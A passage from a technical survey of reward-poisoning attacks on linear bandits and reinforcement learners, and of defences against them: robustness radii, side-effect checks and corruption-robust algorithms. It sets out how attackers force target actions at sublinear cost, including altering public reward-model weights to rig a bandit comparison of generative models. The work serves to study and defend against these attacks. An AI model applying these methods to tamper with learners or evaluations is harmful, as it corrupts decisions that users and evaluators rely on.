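The norm limit can also make an attack impossible. Wang and colleagues state as a corollary that any target is attackable when the arms are orthogonal and have length 1, but their proof lowers the rivals' rewards by "a large enough" amount and ignores the limit. Suppose the arms are the three coordinate axes, θ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0), and the target is the first axis. The best the attacker can do within the limit is to set the other two coefficients to −0.424, which still leaves the target's reward 0.376 below its rivals'. The corollary does hold when the target's reward isn't negative. Jun and colleagues' attack avoids this problem because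 it has no norm limit.

### Why a positive gap is enough

If ε* is positive, the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone and, when the learner picks another arm a, replaces its reward with x_aᵀθ′ plus noise. The target's real rewards also fit θ′, so all the rewards the learner receives are consistent with θ′ being the true parameter and the target being the best arm by at least ε*.

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret goes to zero. Each time the learner picks a rival, its regret in this false world grows by at least ε*, so if its regret after T rounds is R_T, it has picked rivals at most R_T/ε* times. The feature vectors and parameters have bounded length, so each intervention changes the data by a bounded amount on average, and the total change is sublinear in T. The argument uses no other facts about the learner.

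In the example with the rival (0, 1), each intervention lowers the rival's average reward from 0.7 to −0.8, a change of 1.5. If the learner's regret over a million rounds were 1,000, it would pick the rival at most 909 times, so the changes would total at most 1,364. Making each change smaller would raise this bound. With v = 0.2, each change would be only 0.5, but the gap would be 0.1, so the learner could pick the rival up to 10,000 times and the changes could total 5,000.

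### Why standard learners resist otherwise

When the gap isn't positive, some no-regret learner resists every attack with sublinear cost, and Wang and colleagues show that LinUCB can be such a learner. For example, if the rival's feature vector is (1, 0) and the target's is (0.5, 0), the rival's estimated reward and bonus are both twice the target's. LinUCB can then prefer the target only if both arms' scores are negative, which requires the estimated first coefficient to be negative.

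That coefficient has the same sign as the sum, over all past rounds, of the arm's first feature times its reward. Each round in which the learner picks the target adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to this sum on average. Changing a reward by 1 changes the sum by at most 1. The attacker therefore has to change rewards by a total of at least about 0.15 for each pick of the target, or about 1,500 over 10,000 rounds, and this total keeps growing as the rounds continue.

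An offline attacker could force the same target for one batch by lowering the stored rewards until both arms looked bad but the target looked better than the other. The genuine rewards collected afterwards would gradually undo the attack.

The general proof uses the same argument. Suppose an attack succeeds while its total change to the rewards grows sublinearly in T, so LinUCB picks the target in nearly all rounds. The genuine rewards from those rounds outweigh the alterations, so the learner's estimate of the target's reward converges to the true value. The target's bonus shrinks roughly like √(log T/T), while the bonuses of rivals that aren't multiples of the target shrink more slowly because the learner rarely tries them. LinUCB can therefore keep picking the target only if it estimates every rival's reward to be strictly lower than the target's. But such an estimate would give the programme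 a positive gap, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The estimate must also satisfy the norm limit, so the proof assumes a ridge penalty large enough to keep the norm of the learner's estimate below 1. LinUCB with a fixed penalty may not stay below this bound under every attack. The assumption isn't needed in the three-arm example or the example with the rival (1, 0), because the gap in both would be negative even without the norm limit.

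Resistance in this sense depends on both the problem and the target. With the same arms and θ, an attack can be feasible for one target but not for another. Resistance also concerns only targeted attacks, so an attacker who can't force a particular arm might still be able to make the learner perform badly.

### Attacking without knowing θ

The programme uses the target's true expected reward, which an attacker may not know, so Wang and colleagues' two-stage attack estimates it. In the first T₁ rounds, the attacker replaces every reward, including the target's, with rewards from an invented parameter under which the target is best. The learner then picks the target often, and the attacker records the target's real rewards before replacing them. The attacker then estimates the target's true expected reward, solves the programme with that estimate and continues only if the gap is positive. In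 the second stage, the attacker alters only the rivals' rewards, except for one correction.

The attacker makes this correction the first time the learner picks the target in the second stage. It adds enough to that one reward to make up for all the false rewards the target received in the first stage, so the reward can be very large.

A longer first stage gives a better estimate but requires more total perturbation, since the attacker changes every reward in it. Against LinUCB, the best balance is T₁ = √T, which gives a total perturbation of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Against an algorithm designed to withstand corrupted rewards, the order is T^(4/5). Both are sublinear but much larger than the log T that is enough against many learners with unrelated arms.

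In simulations with 30 arms, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, both the two-stage attack and the attack with known θ made the learners pick the target in most rounds, at a sublinear total cost. The two-stage attack cost more, mostly because of its first stage. Wang and colleagues redrew the arms and parameter until the programme classified the target as attackable, so these runs support the claim that a positive gap is enough for an attack to succeed, but don't test whether LinUCB resists attack when the gap is negative.

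### Decisions that follow one another

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends the programme to linear Markov decision processes. At step h of an H-step episode, the expected reward of action a in state s is φ(s, a)ᵀθ_h, where φ(s, a) is a known vector of d features. The next-state probabilities are also linear in φ(s, a). The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy π† in nearly all of T episodes, but can change only the rewards.

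The attacker chooses a false reward parameter θ′_h for every step:

maximise ε over ε and θ′₁, …, θ′_H

subject to q_h(s, π†(s)) ≥ ε + q_h(s, a) for every other action a,

φ(s, π†(s))ᵀθ′_h = φ(s, π†(s))ᵀθ_h and ‖θ′_h‖ ≤ √d.

The first two conditions apply at every step h and in every state s that the target policy can reach at that step. Here q_h(s, a) is the total expected reward, under the false parameters, from taking action a in state s at step h and then following the target policy. When H = 1, the programme reduces to the bandit programme, up to the scale of the norm limit.

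As in the attack on batch reinforcement learning, the target policy's action takes the place of the maximum over next actions:

q_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ′_h + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′|s, a) q_{h+1}(s′, π†(s′)).

No reward follows the last step, so q_H is linear in θ′_H. One step earlier, q_{H−1} is a linear function of θ′_{H−1} plus an average of values that are linear in θ′_H. Because the transition probabilities are fixed, the same argument applies at each earlier step, and every q-value is an affine function of the reward parameters. The only nonlinear constraints are the norm limits, which are convex.

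In the earlier two-state example, staying earns 1 and moving to the other state earns 0. Suppose each episode has two steps and starts in the first state, and the target policy always moves. There is one feature for each state–action pair, so the parameters are the rewards. Offline, the smallest attack swapped the two rewards. Online, raising the reward for moving would require too much total change, since the learner would collect the raised reward at every step of every episode. The attacker can instead lower the reward for staying to −2 in the first state at step 1 and in the second state at step 2. Moving still earns 0, so the gap is 2, the largest that the norm limit of √4 allows.

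The programme's conditions cover only the states that the target policy visits, and they assume that the learner returns to the target policy after any other action. Suppose a different action leads to a state that the target policy never visits, where the target policy's action earns 0 and another action earns 1. The programme counts a reward of 0 there, but the learner could collect the 1. An attacker would have to check that such detours don't earn more than the target policy.

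For the negative case, the paper proves that no attack with sublinear cost can force the target policy on LSVI-UCB, a learner that estimates q-values by ridge regression and adds an exploration bonus. The proof replaces the usual constant ridge penalty with one that grows like √t over the episodes, then shows that the modified algorithm is still a no-regret learner. Because of this change, the paper's description of the learner as a standard, non-robust algorithm is only nearly right. The full proof covers a gap below zero. For a gap of exactly zero, the paper gives only a short argument about the kinds of attack that the programme describes.

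### When the attacker doesn't know the environment

The same paper proposes a two-stage attack for an attacker who doesn't know the rewards or the transition probabilities. In the first stage, the attacker solves a simpler programme to find a direction in feature space that favours the target action over the alternatives in every state on a chosen list. The attacker turns this direction into false rewards, using ridge regression to estimate how each action affects what comes next. Once the target policy provably looks best, the attacker stops adjusting these rewards, and the learner starts to follow that policy.

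The attacker still sees the genuine rewards in the first-stage episodes, and so learns what the target policy earns. In the second stage, the attacker uses this to estimate how much worse each alternative has to look. Another convex programme then finds penalties that make the alternatives look at least that much worse and are zero for the target actions. The attacker also spreads out corrections for the false rewards that the target actions received in the first stage.

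With T₁ = √T episodes in the first stage, the cost is at most of order

d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S T^(3/4),

where S is the number of states, again apart from logarithmic factors. This guarantee depends on many conditions:

- Every episode starts in a listed state, and every action there leads to another listed state. This rules out the detours off the target's path.
- The learner is of a particular optimistic type that builds a model of the environment.
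- Both stages succeed with gaps of order 1/S, and the data cover the features well enough.
- The learner's regret stays within a stated bound after the switch to the second stage. The paper assumes this bound and doesn't derive it.

If either stage fails, the algorithm reports that the target isn't attackable. According to the paper, a different attack might still succeed, as might the same attack with a different list of states.

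The bound is also very loose for runs of realistic length. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total perturbation is at most HT even if every reward is changed as much as possible. With 10 features, 10 steps and 100 states, the bound falls below HT only after about 10²⁰ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. It shows that the total perturbation eventually grows sublinearly, but it is little help in estimating how much an attacker would change the rewards in practice.

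### Do the predictions hold in experiments?

Experiments tested the programme on three simulated control tasks. In Mountain-Car, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, and the attacker wanted it to climb the opposite one. In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot learns to run, and the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In Pendulum, the learner has to balance a pendulum upright, and the attacker wanted it held out sideways.

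None of these tasks is a linear Markov decision process, so the researchers used CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features that make the rewards and transitions approximately linear. Training is partly random, so repeated runs on one task gave different approximations, and the programme classed some as vulnerable and others as robust. The researchers collected 100 environments for each class and ran the attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. They judged success by whether the cumulative cost levelled off and whether the learner adopted the attacker's behaviour.

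| Task | Predicted vulnerable: cost levelled off | Predicted vulnerable: learner adopted the target behaviour | Predicted robust: attack failed by cost | Predicted robust: attack failed by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of the environments that the programme classed as vulnerable and in 5% to 12% of those it classed as robust, depending on the measure. Errors were therefore more common in the robust class. Some may be due to a poor linear approximation. Others may reflect the limited length of the runs, because a cost that is still growing after 20,000 episodes could level off later, and one that seems to have levelled off could start to grow again.

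These results are good evidence that the programme's verdict predicts what happens in the learned approximations, but weaker evidence about the original tasks. The same task could be classed as vulnerable in one training run and robust in another, so the verdict depends on the features as well as the task. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* acknowledges that its guarantee may not hold in the original, non-linear environment, although its conclusion claims that the programme accurately predicts attack success there.

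## What can a defender learn from the attacker's programme?

The norm of the smallest successful perturbation is also a lower bound on the change any attacker must make. If the programme's optimum has a norm of 0.978, no reward change with a smaller norm can make the learner pick that target by the required margin. A defender can therefore solve the attacker's programme with the margin set to zero and use the optimal norm as a measure of safety.

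### The robustness radius

A defender usually cares less about one particular target than about whether the current choice could change at all. Let â be the arm the learner picks now. Rival a catches up with it when

p_aᵀΔ_a − p_âᵀΔ_â ≥ u_â − u_a.

This is a half-space, and its distance from the unaltered log is the right side divided by the length of the vector of coefficients on the left. That vector consists of p_a and −p_â, so its length is √(w_â + w_a). The current choice is safe as long as the perturbation stays out of all K − 1 half-spaces, which gives the robustness radius

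min over rivals a of (u_â − u_a)/√(w_â + w_a).

The perturbations that change the choice form a union of half-spaces, one for each rival. This union is usually not convex, but the defender can still find the distance to it by computing the distance to each half-space with a short formula and taking the smallest. Ma and colleagues don't compute this smallest distance, or radius, though it follows directly from their constraints.

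In the earlier one-feature example, the learner picks arm 1. Arm 2 is 0.210 behind, and its distance is 0.210/√0.18, or 0.495. Arm 3 is 0.479 behind, and its distance is 0.479/√0.25, or 0.958. The radius is the smaller distance, 0.495. The smallest change that ties arms 1 and 2 lowers each of arm 1's nine rewards by 0.117 and raises each of arm 2's by the same amount. If rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, the true radius may be larger but not smaller, so 0.495 is still a valid guarantee.

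A defender may have only a log that somebody could already have altered. The radius also applies to changes from that log back to the genuine one, because changing rewards affects neither the influence vectors nor the bonuses. If the radius is 0.495, a defender who is confident that any tampering had a smaller norm can conclude that the genuine log would have led to the same choice. After a smallest-possible attack, however, the target leads by only the margin ε, and in the attacked version of the example the radius is 0.01/√0.25, or 0.02. A radius this small means that the choice deserves little trust, but it doesn't prove an attack, since near-ties are also common in genuine logs.

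The radius depends on the direction of the context but not its length, since multiplying a context by a positive number scales the gaps and the values of √w_a by the same factor. To cover many readers, the defender takes the smallest radius among them. This minimum can be close to zero, because some readers will be nearly on the boundary between two articles, so the distribution of radii is probably more useful.

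The guarantee covers only changes to recorded rewards, measured by the Euclidean norm. Other kinds of tampering can get around it easily:

- **Added records.** Three fake records for arm 1, each with a reward of 0, bring its upper confidence bound down from 1.126 to 0.900, below arm 2's 0.916. The norm of the changes to existing rewards is zero.
- **Altered contexts.** Suppose each of arm 1's rewards is 0.9. Changing the feature in just one of its records from 1 to 3 lowers its bound to 0.786.
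- **Other norms.** In the same example, the radius is 2.10 for the sum of absolute changes and 0.117 for the largest change.

### Side effects as a warning sign

An attack aimed at one context usually changes the learner's choice in others. Ma and colleagues define the side effect fraction as the share of contexts, weighted by how common they are, in which the attack changes the learner's choice. They estimate it by sampling contexts and comparing the learner's choices before and after the attack.

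In simulations with 5 arms and 2,000 records, the median fraction fell from 0.435 to 0.090 and then 0.035 as the number of features grew. The number of arms had much less effect. With two features, the medians for three different numbers of arms were 0.249, 0.317 and 0.224.

Attacks are harder to notice in high dimensions because the smallest perturbation has less effect on how the arms compare in other contexts. Suppose the learner's data cover all directions about equally, and contexts have length 1. To move arm a's score at x* by s_a, the attack adds about s_a x* to the arm's coefficient vector. In another context x, the score then moves by s_a xᵀx*. If x and x* point in random directions in d dimensions, xᵀx* typically has a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.1 for a hundred. In these simulations the gaps between arms also shrink as d grows, but s_a shrinks with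 them, so the score changes in other contexts become small compared with the gaps.

The attacks on the three Yahoo users changed the choice for 53.9% of test visits when the target was the most common user, 7.5% when it was the middle one and 50.4% (about 82,500 of 163,667) when it was the rarest. The attack on the rarest user flipped only 19 of 8,000 rewards. It probably affected so many visits because real readers' feature vectors, unlike random directions, all overlap, so a change that promotes an article to one reader tends to promote it to the rest.

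Such a large shift should be easy to see by comparing the altered log with the genuine one, as Ma and colleagues did, but a defender doesn't have the genuine log. A news site could only compare tonight's policy with yesterday's, and those differ even without an attack because articles go out of date quickly.

A defender could keep a list of contexts in which the learner's choice should be stable, and check them after each refit. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to preserve the choice in every listed context. Each of these requirements adds linear constraints to the quadratic programme, so the defender can calculate how much larger the smallest perturbation would have to be to go undetected. Minimising the side effect fraction is harder because it means counting changed choices, and Ma and colleagues leave it as an open question.

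### How robust learners change the constraints

The defender can use a learner designed to tolerate corrupted rewards instead of monitoring an ordinary one. The usual theory assumes that the absolute reward changes over T rounds sum to at most C, the attacker's corruption budget. It then bounds the learner's regret, measured with the genuine rewards. The two learners below fit a single coefficient vector θ for all arms.

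*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) presents robust phased elimination, an algorithm for a fixed list of k arms. It runs in phases that roughly double in length. In each phase, it chooses arms that together give good information about θ and plays each of them at least a minimum number of times. It fits θ to that phase's rewards alone, so corruption in one phase can't distort the estimates in the next. It then drops every arm whose estimated reward is too far below the best.

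The allowance for "too far" includes an extra term proportional to C divided by the length of the phase. To get the best arm dropped, an attacker has to push its estimate down past this larger allowance. In terms of the earlier programme, the extra term increases the right side of the constraint and moves the half-space of successful changes further from the genuine data, far enough that an attacker with a budget of C can't reach it.

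He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, let the available arms change from round to round. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, modifies OFUL by giving record i a weight

ω_i = min(1, τ/‖x_i‖_{V⁻¹}),

where V is the weighted version of the usual matrix at the time of the record, and τ is a threshold. Records from poorly explored directions have a large ‖x_i‖_{V⁻¹} and so get a low weight. In these directions a single altered reward would otherwise do the most damage.

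With the weights ω_i, the influence of reward i on the prediction in context x is ω_i x_iᵀV⁻¹x, which is at most τ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. An attacker who changes the rewards by a total of C can therefore move the prediction by at most τC‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. CW-OFUL adds this amount to the exploration bonus, so its upper confidence bounds remain valid under attack. With τ close to √d/C, the addition is about √d‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, which is of no larger order than the bonus OFUL already uses.

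For example, with one feature always equal to 1, λ = 1 and τ = 0.25, the first record gets a weight of 0.25. Right after that record, changing its reward by 1 moves the estimate by 0.2 instead of 0.5. The weights rise as data accumulate and reach 1 after about 25 records. Because the weights depend on the contexts, not the rewards, finding the smallest reward changes in a finished log is still a quadratic programme, but the changes have less influence on the estimate.

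Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the two guarantees are:

| Learner | Regret if C is known | Regret if C is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Robust phased elimination | √(dT log k) + d^(3/2)C log T | The same plus C², for small C |
| CW-OFUL | d√T + dC | d√T if C ≤ √T, otherwise possibly linear in T |

No learner can do much better when C is known, since Bogunovic and colleagues prove that some problems force regret of order dC on every algorithm. The table's bound for "small C" holds only when C is at most √T/(4d(log log d + 18) log T), which is about 0.16 for six features and a million rounds, less than a single flipped click. They also give a weaker bound for any C, in which C² is multiplied by d²(log T)².

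### What robustness costs on clean data

If C is known to be zero, every weight in CW-OFUL becomes 1 and the algorithm is the same as OFUL, so robustness adds nothing to the regret bound. But a learner set up for a corruption budget of C̄ has a regret bound of d√T + dC̄ even on clean data, because it gives early records less weight and explores for longer.

With C̄ = √T, this has the same order as OFUL's regret. Preparing for more corruption than that increases regret. He et al. prove that if an algorithm's regret on clean data never exceeds R_T, a corruption budget of order R_T/d is enough to make its regret linear on some problem. A defender who wants to withstand larger attacks must therefore accept a higher R_T. This also explains why robust learners can exist even though Liu and Shroff's attack works against any bandit algorithm without knowing which one it is. A robust learner increases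 the amount of corruption an attacker needs, but it can't do so without limit while also learning quickly from clean data.

*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) tests an earlier robust version of OFUL that doesn't need to know C. It had more regret than OFUL on clean data, but beat the non-robust learners by a large margin at corruption budgets of 180 or more. In *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026), where actions also use up limited resources, the learner is given a valid bound on C. On clean data, the robust and ordinary methods had the same regret, 0.756% of the benchmark. With a corruption budget of 400 over 20,000 rounds, regret was 1.333% for the robust method and 2.008% for the ordinary one.

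Average regret can hide the main benefit of a robust algorithm. Bogunovic and colleagues ran robust phased elimination, LinUCB and Thompson sampling for 40,000 rounds with a budget of 150. By the end, all three had similar average regret. But in the two worst of ten runs, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling was still growing linearly, while that of robust phased elimination had levelled off.

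An ordinary learner is sometimes robust without changes. Bogunovic and colleagues prove this for a greedy learner that always picks the highest estimate, provided the contexts vary randomly in every direction. Its regret then grows by only about C log T divided by a measure of how varied the contexts are. In their simulations with a budget of 50, regret was still growing linearly after 5,000 rounds when the contexts had no random variation, but had nearly levelled off when they varied enough. Varied contexts make more target contexts attackable in a stored log, as the feasibility theorem showed, but they also help a learner recover if it keeps collecting genuine rewards.

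A low regret bound doesn't protect every decision. The rarest Yahoo user appeared only once in the test visits. An attack that changed only the article shown to that user would add at most 1 to the regret, so it would barely affect the bounds. The robustness radius is the more relevant guarantee for a particular user.

### What the adversary sees before acting

Some robustness results assume that the adversary chooses the corruption before seeing which arm the learner picks. The adversary must then specify a change for every arm, and the budget counts the largest change in each round. He et al. write this budget as C′. It is at least as large as C, which counts only changes to the chosen arm.

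Whether the attacker sees the learner's choice before changing the rewards matters when the learner chooses at random. Suppose a learner picks a rival in a random 1% of 10,000 rounds, and the attacker wants to lower that rival's reward by 0.5 each time. An attacker who sees the choice first makes about 100 changes, for a total of 50. One who must commit in advance has to lower the reward in all 10,000 rounds, for a total of 5,000. A learner can therefore use randomness as a defence against an attacker who must commit in advance. The timing makes little difference for a deterministic learner such as UCB, since an attacker who knows the algorithm and the history can work out the next choice.

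*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the version in which the adversary commits first. It extends a regret bound of d√T + d^(3/2)C from independently drawn contexts to contexts that depend on earlier ones. In *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), the adversary must even decide in advance which rounds to corrupt, and C is the number of those rounds. The regret is of order √(TD(C + log|F|)), where F is the set of possible reward functions and D measures the difficulty of the problem. The result isn't limited to linear rewards, but C multiplies T inside the root, so corrupting √T rounds raises the bound to about T^(3/4).

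Zeng and colleagues describe the adversaries in this literature as typically weaker than those in papers on attacks, because they can't see the learner's actions. But Bogunovic and colleagues, like He and colleagues, assume an adversary who sees both the chosen arm and the noise in its reward. This assumption suits the news site better, because someone who edits a stored log can read which article each visitor saw.

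Other recent work mostly keeps a budget and relaxes other assumptions. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) takes d√T + dC as the optimal rate and studies noise with occasional extreme values, which the earlier proofs rule out. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) requires the learner to have good evidence before it treats two arms unequally, even when some rewards are false. The paper assumes C is known and leaves the case of unknown C to future work.

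### When the attacker changes the reward model

Developers sometimes use bandits to find the best of several generative models without scoring thousands of outputs from each. Each arm is a model, and choosing an arm produces an output, such as an image. A separate reward model scores the output, often using weights downloaded from a public site. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026), the attacker alters those weights before the evaluation starts. The attacker knows the stored outputs the bandit will use but can't change them.

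For a linear reward model, the score of an output with features X is θᵀX, and the attack replaces θ with θ + v. Let S_a be the average feature vector of the outputs the bandit has seen so far from arm a. That arm's average score is (θ + v)ᵀS_a, which is affine in v. If the attacker specifies the sequence of arms in advance, the number of outputs from each arm and every exploration bonus are known at each step. Finding the shortest v is then a quadratic programme, even though the bandit updates after every output. The programme has (T − K)(K − 1) constraints, one for each rival arm in each round after the first K. A faster version adds a constraint only when the bandit is about to choose the best arm, and in tests it needed about log T constraints.

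The programme almost always has a solution if the number of features d exceeds the number of constraints and the outputs vary in every direction. With 3 arms and 100 rounds, 195 features are enough. More features also make the required change smaller. Under stronger assumptions, including d ≥ KT, Hosseini and colleagues prove that the length of v is at most of order

√(T³ log T · log d/(Kd)).

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 features reduces the bound to about an eighth. The rate at which the bound shrinks is more informative than its size. For 3 arms and 100 rounds, ignoring constants, it falls below the length of θ only with about 26 million features. In the simulations, much smaller changes were enough to mislead the learner.

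A simpler case shows where the effect comes from. Suppose an evaluator compares the average scores of two models over n outputs each. As in the theorem, the models' true average feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, each feature has a variance of 1, and θ has length 1 and gives the better model a lead of 1. The smallest v that ties the two models has a length of about

1/√(2 + 2d/n),

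because the difference between the averages has a squared length of about 2 + 2d/n. The 2 comes from the real difference between the models, and 2d/n is noise, which provides an attacker with many directions to exploit. With 100 outputs from each model, the radius is 0.21 for 1,000 features and 0.022 for 100,000. With 10,000 outputs and 1,000 features, it is 0.67.

Random changes to the weights don't have this effect. In Hosseini and colleagues' tests, the success rate was about 25% with no change at all, and adding random noise barely raised it. The attack has to fit chance features of the particular outputs in the log. That may be why shuffling half of the log before running the bandit made the attack much less successful, and shuffling more of it helped further. Hosseini and colleagues consider shuffling only a partial defence. Scoring outputs that the attacker has never seen would probably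 work better, but the defender would have to generate them.

The attack was also tested on two public reward models for images, one that rates how well an image matches its prompt and one that rates its aesthetic quality. The bandit compared five image generators on 30 prompts, with 100 images per generator and prompt. The attack changed only a small subset of the weights. For about 80% of prompts, the success rate was between 90% and 100%. These reward models are neural networks whose scores aren't linear in the weights, so the attack used a linear approximation that improves as the network gets wider. In a synthetic test with one hidden layer, it succeeded every time once the layer had more than 750 neurons.

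Two bandit algorithms designed for corrupted rewards also failed in every trial, against changes of length 0.2 to 0.3 with 1,000 features. This is consistent with the theory of corruption budgets, because an altered reward model changes the score of every output. If the features have a variance of 1, a v of length 0.3 changes a typical score by about 0.24, which adds up to roughly 240 over 1,000 rounds. The largest budget CW-OFUL can tolerate is far smaller, at √1,000, or about 32, unless it has C as an input or accepts higher regret on clean data.

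Rankings based on a learned reward can be misleading even without an attacker. Hosseini and colleagues warn that evaluators who keep adjusting a metric on the same stored outputs can overfit to them. When a metric has more adjustable weights than comparisons, some small adjustment will put almost any model first. An evaluator can check for this by computing the shortest v that changes the winner and comparing its length with how much the weights vary when the reward model is retrained. If the two are similar, the ranking depends on the training run as much as on the models.
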